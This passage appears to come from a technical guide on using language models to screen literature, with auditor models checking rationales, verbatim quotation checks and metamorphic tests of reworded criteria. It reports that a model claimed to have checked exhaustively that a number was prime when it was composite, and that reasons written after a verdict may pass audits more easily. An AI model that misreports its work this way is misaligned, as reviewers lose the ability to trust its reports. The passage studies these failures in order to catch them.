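*TradeoffBench*, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, tests whether models can follow that rule. A program generated simple tasks, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger, along with answers that met or failed five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. Of the 4,200 pairs of answers, 2,566 had a clear winner, 289 were equal and 1,345 were conflicts. In the main test, the models saw only the correct results of the five comparisons, not the answers themselves. Each result was listed as an entry meaning "only A",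 "only B" or "same". The instructions required the models to return "underdetermined" for every conflict and forbade weights, priorities and majority voting.

Six open models, running without a reasoning phase, correctly handled every case with a clear winner and every tie. When the criteria conflicted, the models still named a winner at rates ranging from 9% for Mistral Small 24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

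Some of these verdicts were an effect of position. On 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B chose whichever answer came first, even after the two were swapped. In 577 cases across the six models, a model chose the same answer in both orders, always the one ahead on more criteria. In those cases, the models had applied the majority vote that the instructions ruled out.

A reasoning phase nearly eliminated the errors. Three models worked through all 180 possible patterns of conflict in several formats, with and without reasoning. The table shows these runs alongside a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, read the actual answers.

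| Test | Told to defer on conflicts | Conflicts in which the model named a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, reasoning off | yes | 2,075 of 9,720 |
| Same models, reasoning on | yes | 2 of 9,720 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, reading the answers | yes | 0 of 400 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, reading the answers | no | 176 of 400 |

The last row is closest to ordinary use, where the prompt lists criteria but not how to trade them off. GPT-6.1-sol's own comparisons showed a conflict in all 400 cases, and it could have answered "underdetermined", but it picked a winner in 44% of them. Of these 176 replies, 52 included the premise it had added, most often that one answer met more criteria. Another 119, or 29.8% of all the conflicts, included no such premise, and five were unclear. It picked a winner in 5% of the conflicts where each answer led on one criterion, and in 96% of those where one answer led on four criteria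 and the other on one. The tasks were artificial, and the reply format changed along with the instruction, so the difference between 0 and 176 verdicts may not be due to the instruction alone.

A model can also miss a conflict because it judges the criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of chatbot answers on which four human raters had all found the same conflict between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Although told to defer when the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies. In all 16, its own scores contained no conflict and its verdict followed from them, so recomputing the verdict from those scores would have flagged none of these replies.

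People's scores are not interchangeable either. When Pan and colleagues applied the strict rule to a rater's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that rater's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. When they used the other three raters' average scores instead, it contradicted the choice in 780 cases, or 28.8%.

### What an added trade-off costs

Deferring on every conflict leaves many cases undecided, so a team may prefer to declare a trade-off between criteria. Pan and colleagues measured the effect of deferring using HUMAINE, a collection of human judgements about chatbots. In the 30,425 comparisons they used for evaluation, people had judged task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, and had chosen an overall winner. The strict rule, which defers on every conflict, decided 78.0% of the comparisons. Where the person had a preference, the rule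 contradicted it 0.9% of the time.

They then allowed every weighting that gave each of the four criteria between 0.20 and 0.40. With these limits, three criteria that favour one chatbot always outweigh a single criterion that favours the other. If the single criterion has weight *w*, the other three lead by (1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*, which is at least 0.20 when *w* is at most 0.40. The rule decided 756 more comparisons, bringing the total to 80.5%, but it contradicted people's preferences in 3.9% of the new decisions. The overall error rate stayed just under 1%, so that figure alone would have hidden the higher error rate on the added cases.

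The bounds also determine which cases remain undecided. In a second version, trust and safety could have a weight of up to 0.55. When it was the only criterion opposing the majority, the majority's lead could fall to 1 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.10, so those 238 conflicts stayed undecided, while the other 518 were decided. A team that worries most about one criterion can use such a bound to send those conflicts to a person.

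Undecided cases can also help a team choose which decisions to review first. A simple score with equal weights produced a winner in 26,710 comparisons. For 2,222 of these, or 8.3%, the declared range of weightings did not support a winner. This group contained 263 of the 487 decisions that went against a person's preference, or 54%, whereas a random selection of the same size would contain about 8%. Two statistical models trained on earlier errors found about as many. When comparisons that the person had called a tie also counted as errors, the models found 32% of the errors, compared with 24% for the undecided cases. Teams can look for undecided cases without such training, so the method suits a review that has no labelled errors yet. The study counted errors that would reach a reviewer but did not measure whether the reviewer would correct them.

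### From two answers to include or exclude

Screening means judging one record against a standard, so the test needs some changes. Suppose the insomnia team replaces its strict formula with a score. IC1 (randomised trial), IC2 (adults) and IC3 (a month of follow-up) each have a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, the weights add to 1, and a record needs a score of at least 0.6. A randomised trial in adults with one week of follow-up meets IC1 and IC2. Its score is the sum of those two weights, or 1 minus the weight of IC3, which is between 0.5 and 0.8.

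| Criteria met | Lowest score | Highest score | Supported decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1.0 | 1.0 | include |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.8 | neither |
| One | 0.2 | 0.5 | exclude |
| None | 0 | 0 | exclude |

A model that excludes this trial has given follow-up an unstated weight above 0.4. If the team caps every weight at 0.4, the lowest score rises to 0.6 and the criteria support inclusion. This result also depends on the cut-off, which is a further premise. The comparison of two answers did not need one because a lead of zero already separates A from B. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would also include the trial, without changing the weights.

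Most reviews keep a strict formula like the original one, in which no weighting can make up for a failed criterion. The test of weightings therefore does not apply to them. Pan and colleagues note that vetoes and strict priorities need separate rules. The original formula excludes the trial with one week of follow-up, so a model's decision to include it because it meets most of the criteria contradicts the formula.

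A program can still vary whatever the criteria leave open and check whether the decision changes. For the six-week course, it can apply the formula twice, counting follow-up once from the first session and once from the last. The results differ, so the record is underdetermined. The ambiguity would not matter if the record failed another criterion. If a protocol leaves unclear how to combine two inclusion criteria, the program runs the formula once with AND and once with OR. If a fact is missing, it runs the formula once with "yes" and once with "no", which for this formula gives the same result as three-valued logic.

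A program should record missing facts separately, though. Pan and colleagues likewise give incomplete input its own flag, because missing facts do not show that the criteria are at fault.

The main weakness of this approach is that someone has to list the possible readings first. Disagreement between models can suggest where to look for them, but agreement does not prove that a criterion is clear, because models can share the same reading of an unclear criterion, and that reading may be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several models with human raters on seven sets of texts, mostly using graded criteria. On all seven, the models agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On six, most of the models gave lower ratings on average than people did, perhaps because the raters followed conventions that the criteria did not mention.

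### An attempt to repair the criteria

If unclear criteria cause errors, rewriting them should help. Huotala and colleagues tried this on seven software engineering reviews that combined low accuracy with low agreement between models. One researcher edited the criteria and another checked the changes, following six rules:

1. Spell out abbreviations.
2. Split criteria that contain several conditions.
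3. Remove criteria that a title and abstract cannot answer, such as the year of publication.
4. Turn negative wording into positive wording.
5. Otherwise keep the original wording as far as possible.
6. Look up vague terms in the published review and add its definitions.

Eight models then screened 448 papers under the new criteria, with code combining their answers as before.

| Average of eight models | Original criteria | Edited criteria |
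|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models (AC1) | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| Recall | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Relevant papers lost | 95 | 89 |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The models still lost 83% of the relevant papers. Nearly half of the improvement came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lost 21 fewer papers, while the other seven lost about three fewer each. DeepSeek's correlation coefficient also fell, from 0.14 to 0.08. Clearer wording may not explain the whole gain, because under a formula that requires a record to pass every criterion, deleting criteria can only let more records through.

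The individual edits show how hard it is to remove an ambiguity. One criterion excluded articles that were not written in English and articles that described prototypes without considering methods. Huotala and colleagues split it in two and present the result as evidence for splitting, but the split isolated the difficult condition without making it easier to judge. Agreement was perfect on the language condition but 0.42 on the methods condition, compared with 0.47 for the original criterion.

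In a review of minimum viable products (early versions of a product released to test demand), an inclusion criterion read "Do not mainly comprise software development-related MVPs". Taken literally, it admits the papers the review meant to leave out. The editors moved it to the exclusion criteria, spelled out the abbreviation and reworded it, and agreement rose from 0.14 to 0.75. The new version also dropped the word "mainly", so it could exclude a software paper that includes one hardware product. On another criterion in the same review, agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.13 after editing. Huotala and colleagues acknowledge that their versions may depart from what the original reviewers intended, whereas a team editing its own criteria could at least discuss what it meant.

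O'Herlihy and Català had their checking model assess the same 37,286 Reddit decisions under three versions of one community's rules, each with a different level of detail. More specific rules lowered the share of ambiguous cases by 10.8 percentage points but barely changed the share of defensible decisions. This measures how much room for interpretation the rules leave, and does not show that the decisions improved. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrowed two methods from law, repeatedly redrafting rules to make them less ambiguous and instructing models in how to interpret them. It reports "initial promise" for both.

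People who cannot put their priorities into words can give examples instead. Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier conflicts from each of 80 raters and kept only the weightings that matched the rater's choices. All but two raters had at least one matching weighting. Narrowing the weightings this way settled 110 more comparisons, but 15% of the new verdicts went against the rater's preference, compared with 0.7% under the strict rule. A few examples are therefore a weak basis for deciding new cases automatically.

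### Sending back the case or the criteria

When a fact is missing from the abstract, the case should go to a person who can open the full text, because editing the criterion cannot supply the fact. But if abstracts almost never give the information a criterion needs, such as the year of publication, the team should remove that criterion from the model's instructions and check it against the database entry.

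When a term is unclear or two criteria compete, a person who receives only the case has to choose a reading, as the model did, and a colleague might choose another. Four raters agreed on the conflict in each of 23 pairs of chatbot answers. On seven of those pairs, raters preferred opposite answers overall, and on four of the seven, raters who had given identical scores on every criterion still disagreed about which answer was better. Raters never preferred opposite answers on the 50 pairs without a conflict. When the criteria do not settle a case, the decision may therefore depend on who receives it.

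In these cases, the team should review the criteria as well as the record. It might decide that follow-up starts after the last session and write this into IC3. It would then have to rescreen every record that the new wording could affect, including those already excluded. The guidelines that Huotala and colleagues cite allow reviewers to refine criteria during the search. The flag should name the criterion and the competing readings, because the label "uncertain" alone would leave the team to work out the problem again.

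A criterion that keeps producing odd records needs new wording, but a single odd record may need only a decision and a note of the reason. Some vagueness is deliberate. O'Herlihy and Català explain that Reddit keeps its rules broad to cover new situations, and that very specific rules can create loopholes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how cases that fit no category lead qualitative researchers to rethink their categories. A review team in a young field may have the same reason to leave a term open at first, as long as people decide the borderline records and keep a list of their rulings.

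## Checking whether the written reasons support the decision

Many screening prompts also ask for reasons in ordinary sentences, which a formula cannot compare with a decision. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that labelled each paper relevant or irrelevant and explained why, so that people could inspect a sample of the explanations and improve the criteria. One search returned 14,595 records, too many for anyone to read every explanation. A second language model, the auditor, can read every explanation alongside the criterion and the decision, and report whether the explanation supports the decision.

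### The auditor's instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, used an auditor to check models that grade answers to medical and scientific questions. The grading model, or judge, decides whether an answer meets a criterion and writes a short critique, which corresponds to the rationale in screening. For true-or-false decisions, the auditor follows these rules:

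- A "true" is consistent only if the critique supports every required part of the criterion.
- A "false" is consistent if the critique identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient.
- The pair is inconsistent if the critique contradicts the decision, fails to justify it or is too vague to support it.

When the judge gives a score from 0 to 10, the auditor checks whether the score reasonably summarizes the critique, allowing small differences. This version also instructs the auditor not to mark a pair inconsistent just because it would have graded the answer differently. An auditor for screening needs the same instruction. Without it, the auditor acts as a second screener, and its flags mix unsupported decisions with decisions it merely disagrees with.

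An auditor that sees the decision can also agree with it too readily. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) cites research in which a judging model's assessment shifted towards a score already in the prompt, even when the instructions were to disregard it. A team can avoid this by hiding the decision and having the auditor name the one implied by the criterion and rationale alone. A program then compares this with the actual decision.

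*On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a similar design on 250 questions about images. A judge model read each question and another model's written reasoning, without the image, and predicted the answer. Its prediction matched the other model's answer in 94.3% of cases. People who read the same text matched that answer in 86.2% of cases and agreed with the judge in 83.3%. Some of the people's misses may have been slips, but the judge evidently inferred the answer from the reasoning more reliably than people did.

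The rule that a missing part justifies "false" needs changing before it is used in screening. It works for answers to medical questions, because an answer that omits a required warning has failed the criterion. But an abstract that omits the length of follow-up may still describe a study that meets IC3, the insomnia review's requirement of at least one month. Under the original rule, the auditor would accept "exclude, the abstract does not mention follow-up", although the team keeps records whose eligibility is undetermined. The auditor's instructions therefore have to state that missing information never supports an exclusion.

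A rationale for including a paper must address every criterion, whereas one failed criterion is enough to justify an exclusion. "Include, randomised trial in adults" would therefore fail the check because it doesn't mention the follow-up criterion. A team can ask the model for a reason on each criterion, or audit only the exclusions, since someone will open the full text of the included papers anyway.

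Before checking whether the reasons support the decision, a program has to separate the two. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, does this with fixed rules. A missing, ambiguous or conflicting decision counts as invalid, and a labelled rationale cannot override the verdict that precedes it. The last rule matters for an audit because if the program inferred the decision from the rationale, the two would always agree and the auditor could not detect any inconsistency.

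### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a smaller model whose only task is to determine whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In screening, the first text would be the rationale, and the second would state the decision, for example "This trial has less than one month of follow-up". The rationale "participants were questioned once, a week after treatment" implies that statement, "participants were followed for six months" contradicts it, and a vague rationale such as "not suitable for this review" does neither.

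Such a classifier needs little computation, so a team can run it on every record. However, it takes no instructions, so the team has to write any exceptions and the treatment of missing information into the statements. It also needs a separate statement for each criterion and a program to combine the results. A general language model can read the full list of criteria with its exceptions, but it needs more computation and may give different answers to the same request.

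Neither kind of model can show that the rationale is true. For example, the rationale "Follow-up too short" supports excluding the insomnia record even if the abstract doesn't give the length of follow-up.

### Reasons before or after the decision

Zhang and colleagues used their auditor to compare ways of prompting a judge. Two small models wrote the answers, and two other models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (about 3 billion parameters) and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, graded them. The researchers tested each combination of writer and judge on both medical and scientific questions, for a total of eight settings. The auditor was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as GPT-OSS-20B. The consistency score for each setting was the share of successfully audited pairs that the auditor found consistent.

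| Comparison | Result on consistency |
|---|---|
| Critique after the verdict, against critique before it | Higher in seven of eight settings |
| True or false, against a score from 0 to 10 | Higher in seven of eight settings |
| All criteria in one request, against one request each | Much lower for the 3B judge, mixed for the 20B judge |

The counts do not show how large the differences were. The second comparison may partly reflect the auditor's rules, because one named defect is enough to justify "false". A score of 3 has to fit a description of how much is wrong, and the same description might fit a 5 better. The third comparison supports asking about each criterion separately, at least with small models.

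The first comparison suggests that reasons written to fit a decision may pass the check more easily than reasons written beforehand, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this inference. A critique written after the verdict is likely to fit it, just as criterion-level answers may fit a decision that the model has already given. When the critique comes first, it may conflict with the verdict, and the auditor can see the mismatch.

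A model might wrongly exclude the insomnia record whether it writes its reasons or its decision first. With reasons first, it might write "no follow-up is reported, so the trial could still qualify" and then "exclude", which the auditor would flag. With the decision first, it might write "exclude, follow-up too short", which would pass. If the team chose the order that produced fewer flags, the record would still be wrongly excluded, but the auditor would no longer flag it.

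Another possible explanation is that putting the verdict first improves the decisions. A small judge may reason correctly and then return the wrong verdict, as Gemini did with some negated criteria in the software engineering reviews, and this order might prevent such slips. It was the most accurate order in five of the eight settings, although the reference labels came from a vote of three models, including the auditor. The consistency score cannot show whether the decisions improved or the reasons only fit them better, nor whether the reasons caused the decisions. A team should compare prompts on records that experts have labelled, and use the auditor only to find cases worth reading.

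### Requiring quoted evidence

To check whether a reason is true, a program has to compare it with the record. This is easier if the model must copy out the passage it relies on. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool for screening that has the model do this. For titles and abstracts, the model returns each passage with its exact position in the text. For full papers, it returns two to five verbatim quotations with page numbers, and the tool finds and highlights them in the document. Kataoka and colleagues have not yet evaluated how accurate the full-paper quotations are.

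A string search, which looks for a quotation's exact characters in the record, can detect invented quotations but also rejects many genuine ones. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) ran such a search on about 5.2 million quotations from descriptions of plants and animals and found 93.5% of them in the source text. Many of the others failed for technical reasons, for example because the database stored quotation marks in a different form or because the evidence came from fields that the search did not cover.

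*GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions on Canadian law, handles this by sorting quotations into levels:

1. The quotation is identical to the source.
2. It is identical once differences in spacing and text formatting are removed.
3. It is identical once quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation are removed too.
4. It joins separate fragments, and each fragment occurs word for word in the source.
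5. At least half of the fragments occur in the source.
6. None of the above applies.

The fourth level was needed because the model often joined the opening words of a legal provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them. A simple search would have flagged these legally valid quotations as fabricated. GRACE removed questions whose citations fell into the last two levels.

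An accurate quotation can still mislead. Suppose an abstract reads "Participants were followed for two weeks in the pilot and for six months in the main trial". Quoted alone, the first six words suggest that the trial fails IC3. The auditor should therefore receive the quoted words with the whole sentence, and preferably the sentences around it.

### Does the passage bear on the criterion?

Once the program has found the passage, the auditor has to judge whether it supports the reason. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often verbatim quotations support the clinical claims that models use them to back up. A program removed quotations that were not verbatim, and another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then judged the rest under a strict and a lenient standard.

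| Model that wrote the claims | Supported, strict | Supported, lenient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 62.4% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 99.8% |

The choice of standard made a large difference, even though every quotation had passed the string search. Long claims did worse for two of the three models. With GPT-5.4 mini, the strict rate was 77% for claims of fewer than 25 words and 52% for claims of 35 words or more. Written reasons would probably be easier to check if the screening prompt asked for one short reason and one passage per criterion instead of a paragraph about the whole record.

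In their study of roles and model size, Pavlíček and colleagues hid from the auditor what each quotation was supposed to prove. Two models proposed quotations for or against a factual claim, and code confirmed that the quotations existed. The auditor then read the claim and the quotations and classified each quotation as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither. Code accepted a quotation only if this classification matched the proposed one and no other rule blocked it. When suitable evidence was available, the auditors accepted between 48% and 58% of the proposed findings. Most rejected findings failed because the auditor classified the quotation as neither supporting nor refuting the claim.

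The researchers then replaced the relevant evidence with passages written for other claims. The share of accepted findings dropped to 12% with one auditor and 8% with another, but the procedure still reached a verdict on 38 and 25 of the 300 claims, respectively. Some of these passages may have been relevant, since most of the verdicts were correct. But a quotation about "a prank website called React 365" was clearly irrelevant to the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. Both proposing models used it to refute the claim, and a 9-billion-parameter auditor agreed, while a 27-billion-parameter auditor found no connection.

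This exact mistake is less likely in screening, because all the quotations come from the right record. But abstracts also describe earlier studies. A sentence such as "previous trials followed patients for only two weeks" is a genuine quotation about follow-up, but it describes earlier trials, not the one under review.

Some facts also need two passages to support them. For example, one sentence might give the end of the course as week six, and another might give the last questionnaire as week twelve. A reader needs both to work out that the follow-up lasted six weeks. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports two correct verdicts that failed a check for this reason. The judge had marked each passage as partial support, but the rule required one passage that supported the claim by itself. An auditor should therefore read all the passages for a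 criterion together.

### Both checks on the insomnia record

Suppose the abstract says that adults "were randomly assigned to a three-week online programme or a waiting list" and does not mention follow-up. The team requires a quoted passage for any criterion that excludes a record, and has told the auditor that missing information cannot justify an exclusion. The table shows four replies that wrongly exclude the record.

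| Reason given | Passage quoted | Reason supports exclusion? | Passage in the abstract? | Passage bears on IC3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up is too short | none | yes | no passage to check | not applicable |
| Follow-up lasted two weeks | "followed for two weeks" | yes | no | not applicable |
| Follow-up is too short | "a three-week online programme" | yes | yes | no, it gives the length of treatment |
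| Follow-up is not mentioned | none | no | no passage to check | not applicable |

Each of the four replies fails at least one check, so all four reach a person. The requirement to quote catches the first, the string search catches the second, the auditor of evidence catches the third, and the auditor of reasons catches the last. The auditor of reasons misses the other three because each contains a reason that would justify exclusion if it were true. Those three would also pass the recomputed formula if the model had answered "no" on IC3.

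The requirement to quote evidence cannot extend to exclusion criteria. Few abstracts state that the participants were not animals, so a model could not quote evidence for every "no" on an exclusion criterion. An answer of "unclear" needs no quotation either, since there is no passage to quote. If the team required a quotation for every answer, the model might supply irrelevant ones, and the auditor would flag many sound decisions.

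### How often auditors are wrong

The figures on how well auditors agree with people come from other tasks and vary widely. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra judged whether explanations of persuasive images were well grounded. Of the 247 explanations it accepted, a majority of human raters also accepted 238, or 96.4%. It was stricter than the raters, rejecting 33 of the 271 explanations that a majority of them accepted. In screening, such needless flags are less harmful than missed problems. The model cost about 1.7 cents per explanation, compared with an estimated 60 cents for three human raters.

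Auditors did much worse on legal texts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked models whether passages from human rights cases supported the outcome and were sufficient to explain it. The models' agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 30 documents. However, the models also judged the same document inconsistently from one rationale to the next, while the expert's judgements were stable.

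People sometimes disagree about what counts as a contradiction. In *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026), five annotators read evidence about the grammar of various languages and predicted a feature of each language. They agreed closely on the predictions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.888, a measure like Cohen's for more than two raters. They also checked whether a model's rationales contradicted the evidence. On average, they found contradictions in 20.9% of the rationales, but their agreement on this task was only 0.415. An auditor's score against a single human rater therefore depends partly on who the rater is. A team testing its own auditor should have at least two people label the same rationales and should decide in advance how vague a reason may be. For example, "Not relevant" is too vague to check, but it may accompany a good decision.

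Auditors can also mistake careful wording for careful work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) compared how an auditor model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and experts looked for scientific answers reached by shortcuts. The auditor tended to assess whether the text looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the answering model had carried out the decisive steps. In one case, a model claimed to have tested exhaustively whether a number was prime. The auditor accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1867. Similarly, the statement "all criteria checked against the abstract" at the end of a screening rationale is not a reason to trust the rationale more.

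### Errors shared with the screening model

If the auditor misreads a criterion in the same way as the screening model, it will find nothing wrong. The rationale may cause this by restating the criterion inaccurately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined judges who wrongly approved solutions to ARC puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. In 89% to 100% of these errors, the judge had adopted the rule proposed in the solution and tested the solution against it. In screening, a rationale might replace "at least one month of follow-up" with "at least one month of treatment". The auditor should receive the criterion's original wording and an instruction to ignore any restatement.

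Both models may also misread the criterion in the same way from the start. If both place Volvo Trucks outside the software industry, as some models did in the software engineering reviews, the auditor will pass a rationale based on that reading. A quotation that describes Volvo Trucks as a vehicle manufacturer would not reveal the misreading, because the quotation is genuine and the problem is how the models interpret the criterion.

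Using an auditor from another developer did not help in the fact-checking study of roles and model size. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much two models' errors overlapped, on a scale where 0 is the overlap their accuracies alone would predict and 1 means that they fail on the same claims. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.78, while two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

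Qwen 27B had judged some claims wrongly by itself. When the procedure with an auditor reached a verdict on these claims, 24 of 52 verdicts were wrong with Qwen 27B as the auditor and 32 of 59 were wrong with Gemma, a difference small enough to be chance. A team should choose an auditor by testing it on known errors of its screening model, since a model from a different developer may make the same mistakes.

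The choice of auditor largely determines the outcome. Procedures with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models had proposed the quotations. When the proposing models were the same but the auditors differed in size, agreement fell to 72–75%.

### Treating a failed check as a warning

A failed check does not show which decision is correct. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ten models judged 293 claims and labelled each passage of evidence as supporting or refuting the claim, so a program could look for contradictions without an auditor. It found 27 cases, across eight of the models, in which the verdict contradicted every passage the model had assessed with confidence. The passages pointed to the correct answer in 19 of these cases, so a program that always followed the passages would have been wrong in the other eight.

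When a verdict failed this check or one of two others, the system in that study changed it to "not enough information" rather than following the passages. Across the ten models, these changes made 57 correct verdicts wrong and corrected only 22 wrong ones.

In a separate test, the same study used a second request to the model to check claims that seemed to report someone's words, specifically whether the cited passages established who had said what and when. This check withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct. One of the claims was "35% of revenue goes to states", which the program had sent for checking because it treated "states" as a verb. In screening, automatically changing "include" to "exclude" could lose a paper, whereas the opposite change would keep it. A program should therefore leave the decision unchanged and attach the failed check, the rationale and the quoted passage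 for the human reviewer.

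## Testing the decision with reworded criteria and edited records

If the screening model and its auditor misread a criterion in the same way, rereading the reply will not expose the mistake, but running the screening model again on a changed input sometimes will. Even when a team doesn't know whether a record belongs in its review, it often knows whether a change to the input should change the decision. For example, the decision should stay the same if the insomnia team rewords IC3 without altering its meaning, but it should change to "exclude" if the team edits the record of an eligible trial so that the participants are children.

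Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces it to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu for testing programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define the relation behind each test as an implication. If two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand in a certain relation, the model's outputs must stand in a corresponding one:

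*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

Here *f* is the model, *R*ᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and *R*ₒ is the relation between the outputs. A test fails when *R*ᵢ holds and *R*ₒ does not. The table applies this to the insomnia review.

| Test | Input to the second run | Expected relation | Failure signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent criteria | Same record, with IC3 reworded as "exclude if follow-up is less than one month" | Same decision | The decision changes |
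| Broken criterion | A trial that meets every criterion, with its follow-up cut from six months to one week | "Include" becomes "exclude" | The model still includes it |
| Repaired criterion | A trial that fails only IC3, with its follow-up extended from one week to six months | "Exclude" becomes "include" | The model still excludes it |
| Irrelevant edit | Same record, with a new name for the online programme | Same decision | The decision changes |
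| Repeated run | Same record and same criteria | Same decision | The decision changes |

As with the earlier checks, a failure does not show which decision is wrong. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for a paraphrase, and only a person who read both could tell that the first answer was right. Passing is also weak evidence, because a model that places Volvo Trucks outside the software industry will probably do so however the team words the criterion.

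A team also needs tests in which the decision should change. Gemma 7B, which excluded every record in the health review described earlier, would pass the tests for equivalent criteria, irrelevant edits and repeated runs. Because it would include no trials, the team could not test it by breaking a criterion that an included trial met. Only the test that repairs a failed criterion would expose it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem about training in *Position*. They argue that developers should train models for self-consistency, meaning that answers to related inputs fit together, but warn that a model could learn to avoid contradiction trivially by giving overly cautious answers. They would therefore keep rewarding helpful and specific answers too.

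### Five wordings of the same criteria

In *Linguistic Polarity and Decision Architecture in Large Language Model–Based Abstract Screening*, Behrouzian, Meleti and colleagues (2026) compared equivalent criteria using a 2024 Cochrane review of a light-activated antimicrobial treatment for gum disease and disease around dental implants. They repeated the review's search in the medical database Medline, then mixed a sample of 950 other records with the 50 trials the review had included.

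They used four criteria that can usually be checked from an abstract: a randomised trial, adult participants, at least one month of follow-up, and a diagnosis of one of the two diseases. The first three match IC1, IC2 and IC3 of the insomnia review. GPT-5.1 received one abstract and one criterion per request and had to answer "include" or "exclude". Only records that passed one criterion went on to the next, so a single "exclude" removed a record permanently. The researchers ran the procedure with five wordings, then repeated it with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

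| Wording | Follow-up criterion | Recall, GPT-5.1 | Recall, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Include if at least one month | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Negated condition | Exclude if not at least one month | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Double negation | Do not include if not at least one month | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Opposite condition | Exclude if less than one month | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Negated verb | Do not include if less than one month | 0.32 | 0.30 |

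GPT-5.1 kept 36 of the 50 trials under the affirmative wording and 16 under the negated verb. Its accuracy stayed between 94.8% and 95.9% and was highest under the opposite condition, which lost 30 trials. GPT-3.5 Turbo's high recall under the affirmative wording came partly from keeping 264 irrelevant records. The order of the wordings in the middle of the table differed between the two models, but both had the highest recall with the affirmative wording and the lowest with the last two.

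In *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, average recall ranged from 35.6% to 98.8% across 515 prompts. But the prompts gave the models different information, so the range does not measure the effect of wording alone.

The dental results also indicate what an equivalence test can find. GPT-5.1 kept 67 records in total under the affirmative wording and 26 under the negated verb, so the decisions differ on at least 41 records, of which at least 20 are relevant trials. A team that had screened with the negated verb could have recovered those trials by also running the affirmative wording and reading the records on which the two disagreed. The affirmative wording missed 14 relevant trials, and Behrouzian and colleagues do not report whether any other wording kept them.

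### Abstracts that leave out the answer

Most of the lost trials failed on a single criterion. The table shows where GPT-5.1 excluded them.

| Wording | Randomised trial | Adult participants | One month of follow-up | Diagnosis | Trials lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Negated condition | 3 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Double negation | 5 | 22 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| Opposite condition | 8 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
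| Negated verb | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 34 |

The criterion on adults accounts for 92 of the 130 losses. Trials of treatments for gum disease usually enrol adults, but their abstracts often don't mention age. The prompt told the model to use its best judgement when information was missing and still choose "include" or "exclude". Behrouzian and colleagues read the trials that each model had lost under the affirmative wording and found that most of the abstracts only implied or abbreviated the relevant fact, usually the participants' age or the randomised design. The forced choice therefore probably contributed to most of the losses, though the study gives no exact share.

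The five wordings are equivalent only when the relevant fact is known. If the abstract does not give the length of follow-up, a literal reader would have no reason to include the record under "include if at least one month", but would also have no reason to reject it under "exclude if less than one month". Such a reader would therefore keep more of these records under the second wording. GPT-5.1 instead lost more trials under that wording. Behrouzian and colleagues suggest that exclusion wordings make the model more cautious, so that it treats missing confirmation as a failure to meet the criterion.

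Some of the losses may come from their prompt and not from negation itself. Its general instructions were to answer "include" if the article satisfied the criterion, but an article that satisfies "exclude if follow-up is less than one month" should be excluded. A team that tests its own wordings should use neutral labels, such as "condition holds" and "condition does not hold", and should state in every version how to treat missing facts.

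### Adding up the answers

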